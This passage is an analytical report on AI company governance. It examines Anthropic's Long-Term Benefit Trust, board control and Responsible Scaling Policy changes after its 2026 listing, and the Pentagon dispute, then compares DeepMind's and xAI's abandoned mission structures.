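If the Trust freely chooses three of the seven directors and the founders choose three, the designated director has the deciding vote whenever the two groups disagree. The committee can stop the Trust from filling or clearing that seat when both management and staff object. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. That is a fair description of the designated seat, which the Trust needs for its majority, but not of all the Trust's appointments.

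The founders also have a say in whether the process starts. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust controls the board. KSL reports that the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and its president, on the nominating committee. That position allows her to help decide whether to challenge the Trust.

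There is a good argument for consulting employees, because they know more than public shareholders about the company's models and the trustees would have to persuade them before making a drastic change. If OpenAI's old board had needed to make its case to staff before firing Sam Altman, it might have avoided the crisis that followed. But employees also own stock and work for the managers whose conduct may be in dispute. 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic has apparently written into its rules the kind of power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023.

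Employees would not necessarily side with management. Even if they would back a popular chief executive, they might vote against a director who had ignored clear evidence of danger, particularly if some of them had gathered that evidence. Their votes would depend heavily on what the Trust could tell them without revealing information useful to attackers.

### Whether shareholders can still end the Trust

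The clause that lets shareholders override the Trust appears to remain after the listing. 凤凰网 reports that the Trust will continue until 85% of common shareholders vote to end it, or until the Trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. The article mentions this vote when describing what happens after the founders' control ends, so it is unclear whether shareholders can hold one sooner and whether the Class F share would count.

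Counting the Class F share would change the result considerably. The earlier example would then have 2,004 votes, and ending the Trust would take about 1,704 of them. The founders would have 1,104, including those from their own Class A shares, so they could end the Trust with 600 of the other 900 Class A votes, or two-thirds. Outside shareholders could never end it without the founders.

If only Class A shares count, the threshold is 850 of 1,000 votes. Outside shareholders have about 900, so in theory they could reach it against the founders' wishes. But many small shareholders never vote, so 85% of all shares would be extremely hard to reach. The founders could not reach the threshold alone under either rule.

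Anthropic would keep its public purpose even without the Trust. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to the filing as quoted by KSL. But those provisions leave directors wide discretion, so who chooses the directors would matter more than the provisions' wording.

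### If the Trust wants to stop a release

In the earlier example, a model might earn $1 billion in its first three months and might help someone attack a power grid. The trustees want to stop its release, but the founders want to go ahead.

The trustees cannot order a halt themselves. Bilanz says the Trust can block important decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over strategy and daily management. They can give advice, but otherwise have to rely on the directors they elected.

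Those directors would first need to bring the issue to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such decisions. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Two of the Trust's directors are therefore well placed to raise it.

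If the Trust has four directors and they all agree, they can vote four to three to delay a release. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to stop this, because shareholders do not vote on individual releases and the Class F share does not let the founders remove the Trust's directors. If Dario Amodei refused to obey, the board could dismiss him as chief executive. He would remain a director, since the founders control that seat, and most of the staff might support him.

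Anthropic's founders would find it harder than Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's to remove directors by rewriting the rules. Before the listing, the Trust could refuse consent to changes that undermined its right to elect directors, presumably including a new eligibility rule designed to disqualify the directors it chose.

If one of the Trust's four seats is empty, the vote is three to three, the proposal to delay fails, and the model goes on sale. The Trust could elect a fourth director, but finding one has previously taken months. If the empty seat is the designated one, the nominating committee could also send the choice to employees. The same difficulty arises if all four seats are full but the designated director sides with management. By the time employees have voted on a replacement, customers may have been using the model for weeks.

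A split among the founders could affect the outcome more than the Trust could. If Brown, Clark, Kaplan and McCandlish all wanted a delay, they could direct the Class F vote against the Amodeis at the next election of directors. That would also take time, but the prospect of such a vote might make the Amodeis more willing to compromise. Any founder who works closely with the models could warn the others much earlier than a part-time trustee could.

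### If the founders want to stop it

Suppose the founders want to hold the model back and the trustees want to release it. The trustees might think the tests overestimate the danger, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead.

Two of the founders run the company, so they can delay the release by continuing to test the model, without winning a board vote. To overrule them, the Trust needs four directors willing to order the release and perhaps to replace a chief executive who refuses; a tied vote leaves the delay in place. Outside directors would need unusual confidence to insist on releasing a model that its own developers considered dangerous.

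Investors could complain, sell their shares or sue under the rules for public benefit corporations, but they could not elect directors to force the release. Founder control helps safety most in this situation, because an activist investor could not win a board seat over the founders' opposition by promising shareholders faster growth.

Management has a strong advantage in both cases because its decisions go ahead unless a majority of the board stops them. To change course, the Trust needs all of its directors in place and in agreement, while the founders need much less support on the board to get their way. This advantage helps safety if the founders are more cautious than the Trust and harms it otherwise.

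### Suppliers that own shares

Several of Anthropic's suppliers own stock in it. Amazon and Google provide computing power and hold Class N shares. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of stock on November 20. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Broadcom already stood to receive payments for its equipment and to lend Anthropic some of the money for those payments if Anthropic chose to borrow.

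Broadcom's new shares give it almost no power. They represent less than 0.1% of Anthropic, too small a vote to matter even if the founders had no majority. Broadcom's contracts with Anthropic matter more than its shares. If a delayed model left Anthropic short of cash, Broadcom could be worried as a supplier, a lender and a shareholder at once.

Google's share purchase brought in about $10 billion in cash and reduced the further financing that Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. Because that financing came with conditions, replacing half of it with an ordinary share purchase reduced Google's opportunity to withhold money later if it disliked Anthropic's decisions.

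The Class N rules limit suppliers' formal influence by barring Amazon and Google from voting their shares in director elections. If the two companies sold the shares to unaffiliated buyers, the number of Class A votes would rise, but the founders would still have their 50.1%.

But Anthropic would find it hard to replace these companies. In a funding announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic said it had agreements for up to five gigawatts of new computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. It also arranged to use SpaceX's Colossus data centers. Amazon remained its main cloud provider and training partner. Although having several suppliers protects Anthropic from a threat by any one of them, it still has to pay all of them.

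*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Mowshowitz's total for computing commitments is much higher, at roughly $800 billion, perhaps because it includes contracts other than leases. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and private sale. Added to the $131 billion it already had, that would give it about $248 billion, less than a third of Mowshowitz's total.

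Anthropic does not have to pay the full amount at once, and it has large revenues, so the new money could easily cover a three-month delay to one model. It could not as easily cover a longer halt affecting most of the company's products. The founders can outvote all other shareholders, but their votes cannot release the company from a lease.

### Protection for the mission or for the founders

Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, including director elections. It also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings can help a company defend itself if its directors later put safety ahead of profit, because investors who read them can hardly claim to be surprised.

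Mowshowitz thinks the filing should have gone further. He writes that it treats existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, the warnings do less to protect the mission, because a board that later accepts a very expensive delay will have an easier time with shareholders if Anthropic has already told them to expect one.

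Anthropic defends founder control in its filing on the grounds that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They started the company because they were concerned about AI, and nobody else has as much authority with its staff. Founder control is also common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies' shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But this may be because the founders of the best companies are the ones who can demand extra votes, and share returns are not evidence that founders will protect the public.

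Frazier calls Anthropic's structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), he and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discuss what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita studies unequal voting rights and how companies treat people other than shareholders.

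Such commitments often fail because shareholders replace the directors who keep them, and Anthropic's structure prevents that. It protects much less against founders changing their minds, perhaps because a competitor is ahead or because they have come to believe that only Anthropic can be trusted with the technology. The Trust is supposed to guard against that, but it has no power over releases, and management and employees can together contest the choice that gives it a majority.

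Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left. If so, the trustees may be tested most under a chief executive who did not found the company and has no special share. They would have more power over that person than over Dario Amodei, but they would also lose the founders' protection against the public shareholders who elect the other three directors.

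## Anthropic's safety commitments under commercial and political pressure

In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause AI development if its safeguards fell behind, refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes, and told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Its leaders have mostly explained their reasons in public, but there is almost no public record of what the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust thought about these decisions.

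### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people with a basic science degree make biological weapons, the rules required Anthropic to have matching safeguards against misuse and theft.

The last version before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), applied this rule to training as well as release. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed a stricter security level, ASL-3, the company would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If a released model lacked the right safeguards and no temporary measure could make up for them, Anthropic would withdraw it. The company expected to take these steps rarely.

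The promise had several gaps. It set no threshold for cyberattacks, so the model in the earlier example, which might help someone attack a power grid, would not have triggered a pause. Anthropic had also not worked out detailed safeguards for the most capable models. A footnote let the company lower its requirements if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

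### The February 2026 rewrite

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced these rules with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update so far in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

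| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a dangerous threshold before the safeguards are ready | Pause training, or withdraw the model if temporary measures are not enough | No automatic pause |
| Anthropic clearly leads its competitors | The same pause rule | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead disappears |
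| Every competitor with similar models has strong safeguards | The same pause rule | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor goes ahead with weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements if it admits the risk and lobbies for regulation | Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain its reasoning in a published Risk Report |

The two remaining promises to delay apply only to models that could dramatically speed up AI research. The promise about leading the field also requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Competitors keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have that evidence.

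### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had achieved some of its aims. It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, and even a long laboratory trial left the level of risk uncertain. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

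Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a more personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the most dangerous thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either while others continued.

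Karnofsky also wrote that the old rules had put "distortive pressures" on Anthropic's risk assessments. If calling a model dangerous could stop the company's work for years, the people assessing it had a strong reason to conclude it was safe. The criticism is fair, but it applies to any safety rule that costs money when it takes effect. Another solution would have been to let someone outside the company decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

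These accounts are good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders intended. The leaders changed the policy because they expected the pause commitment to become very expensive and no longer believed that keeping it would reduce risk. Karnofsky denies that business goals matter in themselves, but says safety rules should achieve as much as possible per unit of "business pain".

### The charge of a broken promise

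Critics mainly complained that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. Few thought it should pause merely because it had said it would. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. But he argued that it had greatly benefited the company by making work there more acceptable to people worried about AI.

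Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a skeptic that the policy's conditions for a pause were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had meant only that the conditions were clearly stated, not that they would never change.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that its commitments were firmer. He is right that Anthropic could revise the policy, but the old exception for competitors was narrower than the new policy. It applied when a competitor was crossing, or about to cross, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic dropped the general promise before that had happened.

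Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly instead of waiting until it wanted to release a particular model. But he expects the company to use its competitors' behavior to justify almost any release, and fears that other developers will now be less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

### The board's vote and the Trust's advice

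Under the old policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) proposed changes, and the board approved them "in consultation with" the Trust. The new version kept this rule. The board could therefore have rejected the February rewrite, but the Trust could only give its opinion.

Anthropic has not published the directors' vote or the trustees' advice. The trustees may have supported the change, objected to it or hardly discussed it. At the time, the Trust apparently had vacant seats and no specialist in AI safety.

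When Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise, the Trust meant to hold it to its mission had not yet appointed a majority of the board. If the trustees had filled their seats on time, their appointees could have blocked the rewrite. They might not have wanted to, since outside directors could easily have found Karnofsky's argument convincing.

The rewrite did give the Trust one new power. If the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger competitors already create plays a "major role" in its case for going ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The Trust previously had no formal say in such decisions. If Anthropic found that a model posed a high risk but argued that a competitor would soon release something equally dangerous, the trustees could refuse to approve that reasoning. The policy does not specify what would happen if they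 refused, or who decides whether the argument plays a major role.

In April Anthropic strengthened the Trust's position again. Trustees could now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needed their approval for the choice of reviewers, where previously it only had to consult them. Anthropic also committed to brief them regularly. The trustees may have asked for these changes, perhaps because of what happened in February, but Anthropic did not explain where the changes came from. The board could also take these powers away under the same amendment rule, since they are in a voluntary policy and not in the company's charter. A board with a majority of Trust appointees would be less likely to do so.

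### The dispute with the Pentagon

Around the same time, Anthropic kept a different commitment at considerable risk. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but according to the website Corsummit, Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States.

After Anthropic made its objections public, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label for companies considered a potential threat to the security of military systems. The Trump administration also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, with different results.

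On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a saboteur for disagreeing with it (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, 2026). In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to block a related designation while it considered Anthropic's second case, although it agreed that the case needed a quick decision (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026).

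In late August Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that one of her reasons was that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would hardly have done if it feared sabotage. Government lawyers had argued that AI models were so large and opaque that the Pentagon could not inspect them as it would hardware.

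The victory was incomplete because the Washington case, which concerns a different rule, was still pending, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On September 3, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He may have meant the designation at issue in Washington.

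### What the refusal cost

Anthropic could lose the Pentagon as a customer even if it wins in court. Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and MeriTalk reports that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers. A government lawyer said the department intended to finish by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

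The designation threatened Anthropic's commercial sales as well as its military contracts, because companies that sell to the Pentagon might have had to avoid Claude. Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the government's actions "profoundly harm Anthropic". But the company kept growing. Mowshowitz puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and attributes the slower pace of growth mainly to competition from better models. These figures don't show how much more Anthropic would have sold without the dispute.

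The eventual cost is also a poor guide to what the company's leaders risked. When they refused, they could not know that a judge would side with them or that investors would stay. They accepted the risk of losing the federal government and many of its contractors as customers, which is good evidence that they meant what they had said.

### The founders' choice or the structure

The refusal shows that Anthropic put its principles ahead of revenue under pressure from its most powerful customer. It is weaker evidence that the company's structure works, because management wanted to refuse and nobody needed to restrain it.

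Anthropic's structure may have helped it refuse the Pentagon's terms by making it harder for anyone to stop management. Its directors could legally weigh the interests of people affected by surveillance or weapons against lost sales, and outside investors had only one board seat. But an ordinary company controlled by its founders could probably have refused too, by arguing that the contract would damage its reputation or drive away employees. Anthropic has not published how the board or the Trust discussed the terms. The Trust's appointees were still a minority of the board, so they could not have forced a refusal if management had wanted to accept.

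Together, the dispute and the policy rewrite suggest that the founders' judgment mattered more than the governance structure. In early 2026 the same leaders, under the same board and Trust, gave up one commitment and defended another. They had come to think that a unilateral pause would do more harm than good, but they still objected to the two military uses. Mowshowitz similarly has more confidence in an AI company that takes a stand now than in one that promises to do so later.

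Anthropic's mission also conflicted less with its other interests in the Pentagon dispute than it would in a long pause. After refusing the military, Anthropic could still develop models and sell them to everyone else. A pause would affect nearly every customer and employee and reduce the value of all its shares.

### METR and the August risk report

By the autumn, Anthropic had to decide whether AI was speeding up its own research enough to cross the policy's threshold for automated research. The decision would have had much more serious consequences for the company under its old pause promise. AI that improves AI could make every other danger arrive sooner, including dangers for which no developer has prepared.

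Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company meets this threshold if

- its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or
- it observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

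Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A company at double speed would make two years' worth of gains, or 81-fold, in a single year. The July version also made clear that the overall rate of progress has to rise, so AI help does not count if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere.

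Anthropic gave the research group METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

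Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing this evidence could help other developers speed up, which is plausible, and the policy allows redactions for public safety and to protect trade secrets. But the public might also have learned from it how far the August report was wrong.

METR's finding is close to the policy's threshold but does not match it exactly. The policy measures overall progress, which includes progress on well-specified tasks but also on the many research problems that are harder to define and score. Anthropic therefore had some room to argue that it had not yet observed the required doubling.

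### The November threshold decision

On November 10, five days after METR's assessment and nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading, the company announced in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

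The announcement did not trigger a pause. Assuming Anthropic had not amended the policy again since July, its main consequences were these:

- Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers models above the threshold and leaves out important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice.
- Anthropic must delay development if it clearly leads the field or if all its competitors have stronger safeguards, under the conditions set in February.
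- Anthropic must carry out its own safety plans, which include ambitious security research and keeping records of all critical AI development so that it can search them for signs of trouble.

The review requirement may not have applied immediately. Under the policy, it applies to a "highly capable" model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's announcement referred to models it expected to have later. The company could argue that none of its existing models was highly capable. The Trust could settle the matter by asking for a review anyway, which it has been able to do since April.

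The old policy would have required far more. Under version 2.2, a model that crossed the threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development needed at least enough security to stop a hostile government from stealing it. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could reach that level of security in time only by pausing or imposing restrictions with much the same effect. The old and new thresholds are worded differently, so Anthropic might have argued that it had not crossed the old one. Still, less than nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic announced something that might have required a pause under the old policy.

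This timing supports the critics' view that the change had practical consequences. It also gives some support to Karnofsky's concern about distorted risk assessments. If admitting that it had met the threshold could have stopped Anthropic's work just before its stock market listing, the company might have found reasons not to admit it. The new policy made such an admission much easier, but it did so by removing most of the consequences.

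METR's assessment probably influenced the announcement, although the five-day gap does not prove it. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be careful, because investors can sue a company whose filing misleads them. Both explanations suggest outside scrutiny mattered, but no public evidence shows that the board or the Trust pressed management to correct the August report or declare the threshold met. It is also unclear whether the trustees asked for METR's work or approved its selection. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, then send it to the board and the Trust.

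### The statement before the listing

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

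Anthropic's own October filing supports the accusation that it is racing. After reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz concludes that AI that improves AI is central to the company's business plan, that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it, and that the company will slow the development of its most capable models only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic would reply that a careful company at the front of the race is better than a careless one, the same argument it used for the policy rewrite. The argument could be right, but it gives the company a reason to continue under almost any circumstances as long as it has a serious competitor.

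The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 names by November 24. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Their number shows that distrust of the company is widespread, but it adds no evidence about how its board makes decisions. The listing succeeded despite the statement.

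The next Risk Report, due by February 2027, could provide better evidence about the trustees. If Anthropic admits that its most advanced models pose a high risk and justifies continuing mainly by pointing to its competitors, the trustees will have to decide whether to approve that reasoning, and could add their own explanation. Until then, the public has almost nothing by which to judge the trustees, though it can judge Anthropic's leaders by what they have said and done.

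## DeepMind and xAI: mission structures refused or dropped

Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, spent years discussing whether to give it more independence, and refused in 2021. Elon Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2023, and the company gave up that status 14 months later. Neither decision needed the consent of a regulator, a trustee or anyone else who represented the public.

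### The ethics board promised to DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google paid a reported £400 million for it in January 2014 and agreed, as part of the deal, to set up an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who had not taken part in the negotiations, told The Guardian in 2017 that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral" board to oversee its work.

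The public learned of the board only through a leak. In January 2016 Hassabis said that the board had met, that its discussions were confidential and that its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still would not name them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the company's reticence, saying that a board concerned with long-term problems should be set up well rather than quickly.

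The board may have been powerful on paper. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* summarizes a 2019 magazine profile, which reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind created. These claims came from an anonymous source, and neither company has published the agreement. All three DeepMind founders were rumored to sit on the board.

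The reported AGI clause resembles the power that OpenAI's nonprofit once had over Microsoft's licenses. Such a clause is useless in any dispute that arises before AGI is developed. If Google had wanted to put an ordinary DeepMind system into a product that the founders thought harmful, sole control of a future AGI would not have helped the founders stop it.

DeepMind was more open about a second board, which reviewed its health projects and first met in June 2016. Its unpaid members, including the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, were free to criticize the company in public. But Google later moved DeepMind's commercial health work into its own health division, and the board was disbanded. Unilever similarly moved Ben & Jerry's Israeli business beyond the control of that company's independent directors.

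Google's own attempt at outside oversight was even shorter, lasting nine days. On March 26, 2019, it announced an external council to advise it on AI, and employees soon protested against one of the members. Google ended the council on April 4, saying in an update to Walker (2019), *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, that it "can't function as we wanted". The pressure came from staff with ethical objections, not from investors, but Google could abolish the council so quickly because it had no legal standing.

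### The talks that ended in 2021

DeepMind's leaders also negotiated for a different legal structure. The options included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use, according to Singh (2021), *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind*. In Britain that form is often a company limited by guarantee, which has no shares for a parent to own. The founders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

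Google called off the talks in late April 2021. Both accounts draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report, and Google has not published its side of the negotiations, but its financial interest is clear. It had bought DeepMind, was covering the lab's large losses and wanted to earn money from the lab's research. A nonprofit structure would have made Google give up an asset it had paid for, and perhaps keep funding it.

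Independence would not have solved DeepMind's need for money either. The company would probably have had to depend on Google as a supplier or find new investors, as OpenAI did in 2019, and those investors would have wanted rights of their own.

The founders' main leverage was a threat to leave, as it was for OpenAI's employees in 2023. But Hassabis and Legg stayed at DeepMind after the talks failed, and the staff staged no comparable revolt.

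### Safety decisions inside Google

Under the arrangement reported in 2021, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. techyes identifies the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council. This reversed the idea behind the 2014 promise, which was that a neutral board would oversee what Google did with DeepMind's technology.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. This gave him influence over much more of Google's AI, but as an executive the company can replace.

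Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a voluntary policy on dangerous abilities, in May 2024. Under the February 2025 version, when a model comes close to a threshold for such abilities, internal bodies review and approve a plan for dealing with the risk. The framework's examples of these bodies are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It is unclear whether the council reported in 2021 still has a role, or what became of the 2014 agreement.

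Suppose Google's safety researchers wanted to delay the model from the earlier example, which might earn $1 billion in three months and might help someone attack a power grid. They would have to persuade these councils and, if senior management disagreed, the leaders of Google and its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's directors could lawfully approve the delay under the business judgment rule, but there is no one with a separate duty to the public who could require it. Outside shareholders could not easily force a release either, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's votes.

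Some of the people on Google's councils may be better qualified to judge a dangerous model than the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and they are much closer to the work. But council members have no protection if they reach a conclusion that would cost Google money, because the managers they might obstruct can overrule them, reassign them or dissolve the council.

### xAI's fourteen months as a public benefit corporation

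Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation. Its purpose, as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, is to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. This repeats the state's definition of a general public benefit and does not mention AI or safety.

The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* requires directors to consider how their decisions affect shareholders, employees, customers, communities and the environment. Directors may weigh these interests as they see fit unless the company has chosen to prioritize a specific public benefit. As in Delaware, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, and the company does not have to pay damages for failing to create a public benefit.

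Nevada has stricter reporting rules than Delaware. A benefit corporation must publish an annual report on its website, if it has one, and its board must say whether the company materially failed to pursue its purpose. The board makes this assessment itself, using a standard developed by an independent organization, and nobody has to audit the result. The Decoder wrote that an outsider would have to assess xAI every year, but the law does not require this. If xAI's financial year matched the calendar year, its first report would have been due around the end of April 2024. It is unclear whether the company ever published one.

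On May 9, 2024, xAI ended its status as a benefit corporation. It has given no public reason. Less than three weeks later, it announced a $6 billion funding round. The new investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but there is no public evidence that they asked for the change.

### The vote that Nevada required

This step is much harder in Nevada than in Delaware, where a simple majority of the voting stock is now normally enough. Nevada requires at least two-thirds of the votes in every class or series of shares, including those that normally have no vote.

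Suppose a company has 700 common shares, mostly owned by its founder, and 300 preferred shares owned by investors. To end its benefit status in Nevada, it needs the votes of 467 common shares and 200 preferred shares. The owners of 101 preferred shares, about a tenth of the company, could block the change even if everyone else supported it.

If xAI followed the law, then, its investors must have overwhelmingly agreed with Musk, though the company has not published the vote. The high threshold protects a minority of investors from a controlling founder, but it doesn't protect the public when the founder and investors want the same thing. The law also favors investors who dislike benefit corporation status. Shareholders who object when a company adopts that status can make it buy their shares at market value, but the section on giving up the status contains no such right.

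The change also made xAI's later mergers easier. A Nevada benefit corporation needs the same two-thirds vote of every class to merge in a way that would end its status, or to sell substantially all its property outside the normal course of business. After May 2024 those requirements no longer applied to xAI.

Attorneys general could resist OpenAI's restructuring because a charity's assets were at stake. xAI was funded by investors and had no charitable assets to protect. This difference also affects whether Musk was hypocritical, as critics charged, because he had first sued OpenAI in February 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. He could consistently argue that a charity should keep its promises to donors while a company funded by investors may change its form. xAI's quiet decision to drop its public benefit corporation status is harder to reconcile with its earlier public commitment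 to benefit society.

### How the change became public

The filing was in Nevada's public records, but the news took more than a year to spread. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among AI companies that had become PBCs, and xAI's own lawyers called the company a PBC in a court filing the same month.

MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts that CNBC first reported the change in August 2025, using records from Nevada's secretary of state. By then xAI had merged with Musk's social media company, X, without becoming a benefit corporation again. A missing annual report could have alerted people earlier, but apparently nobody outside the company was checking for one.

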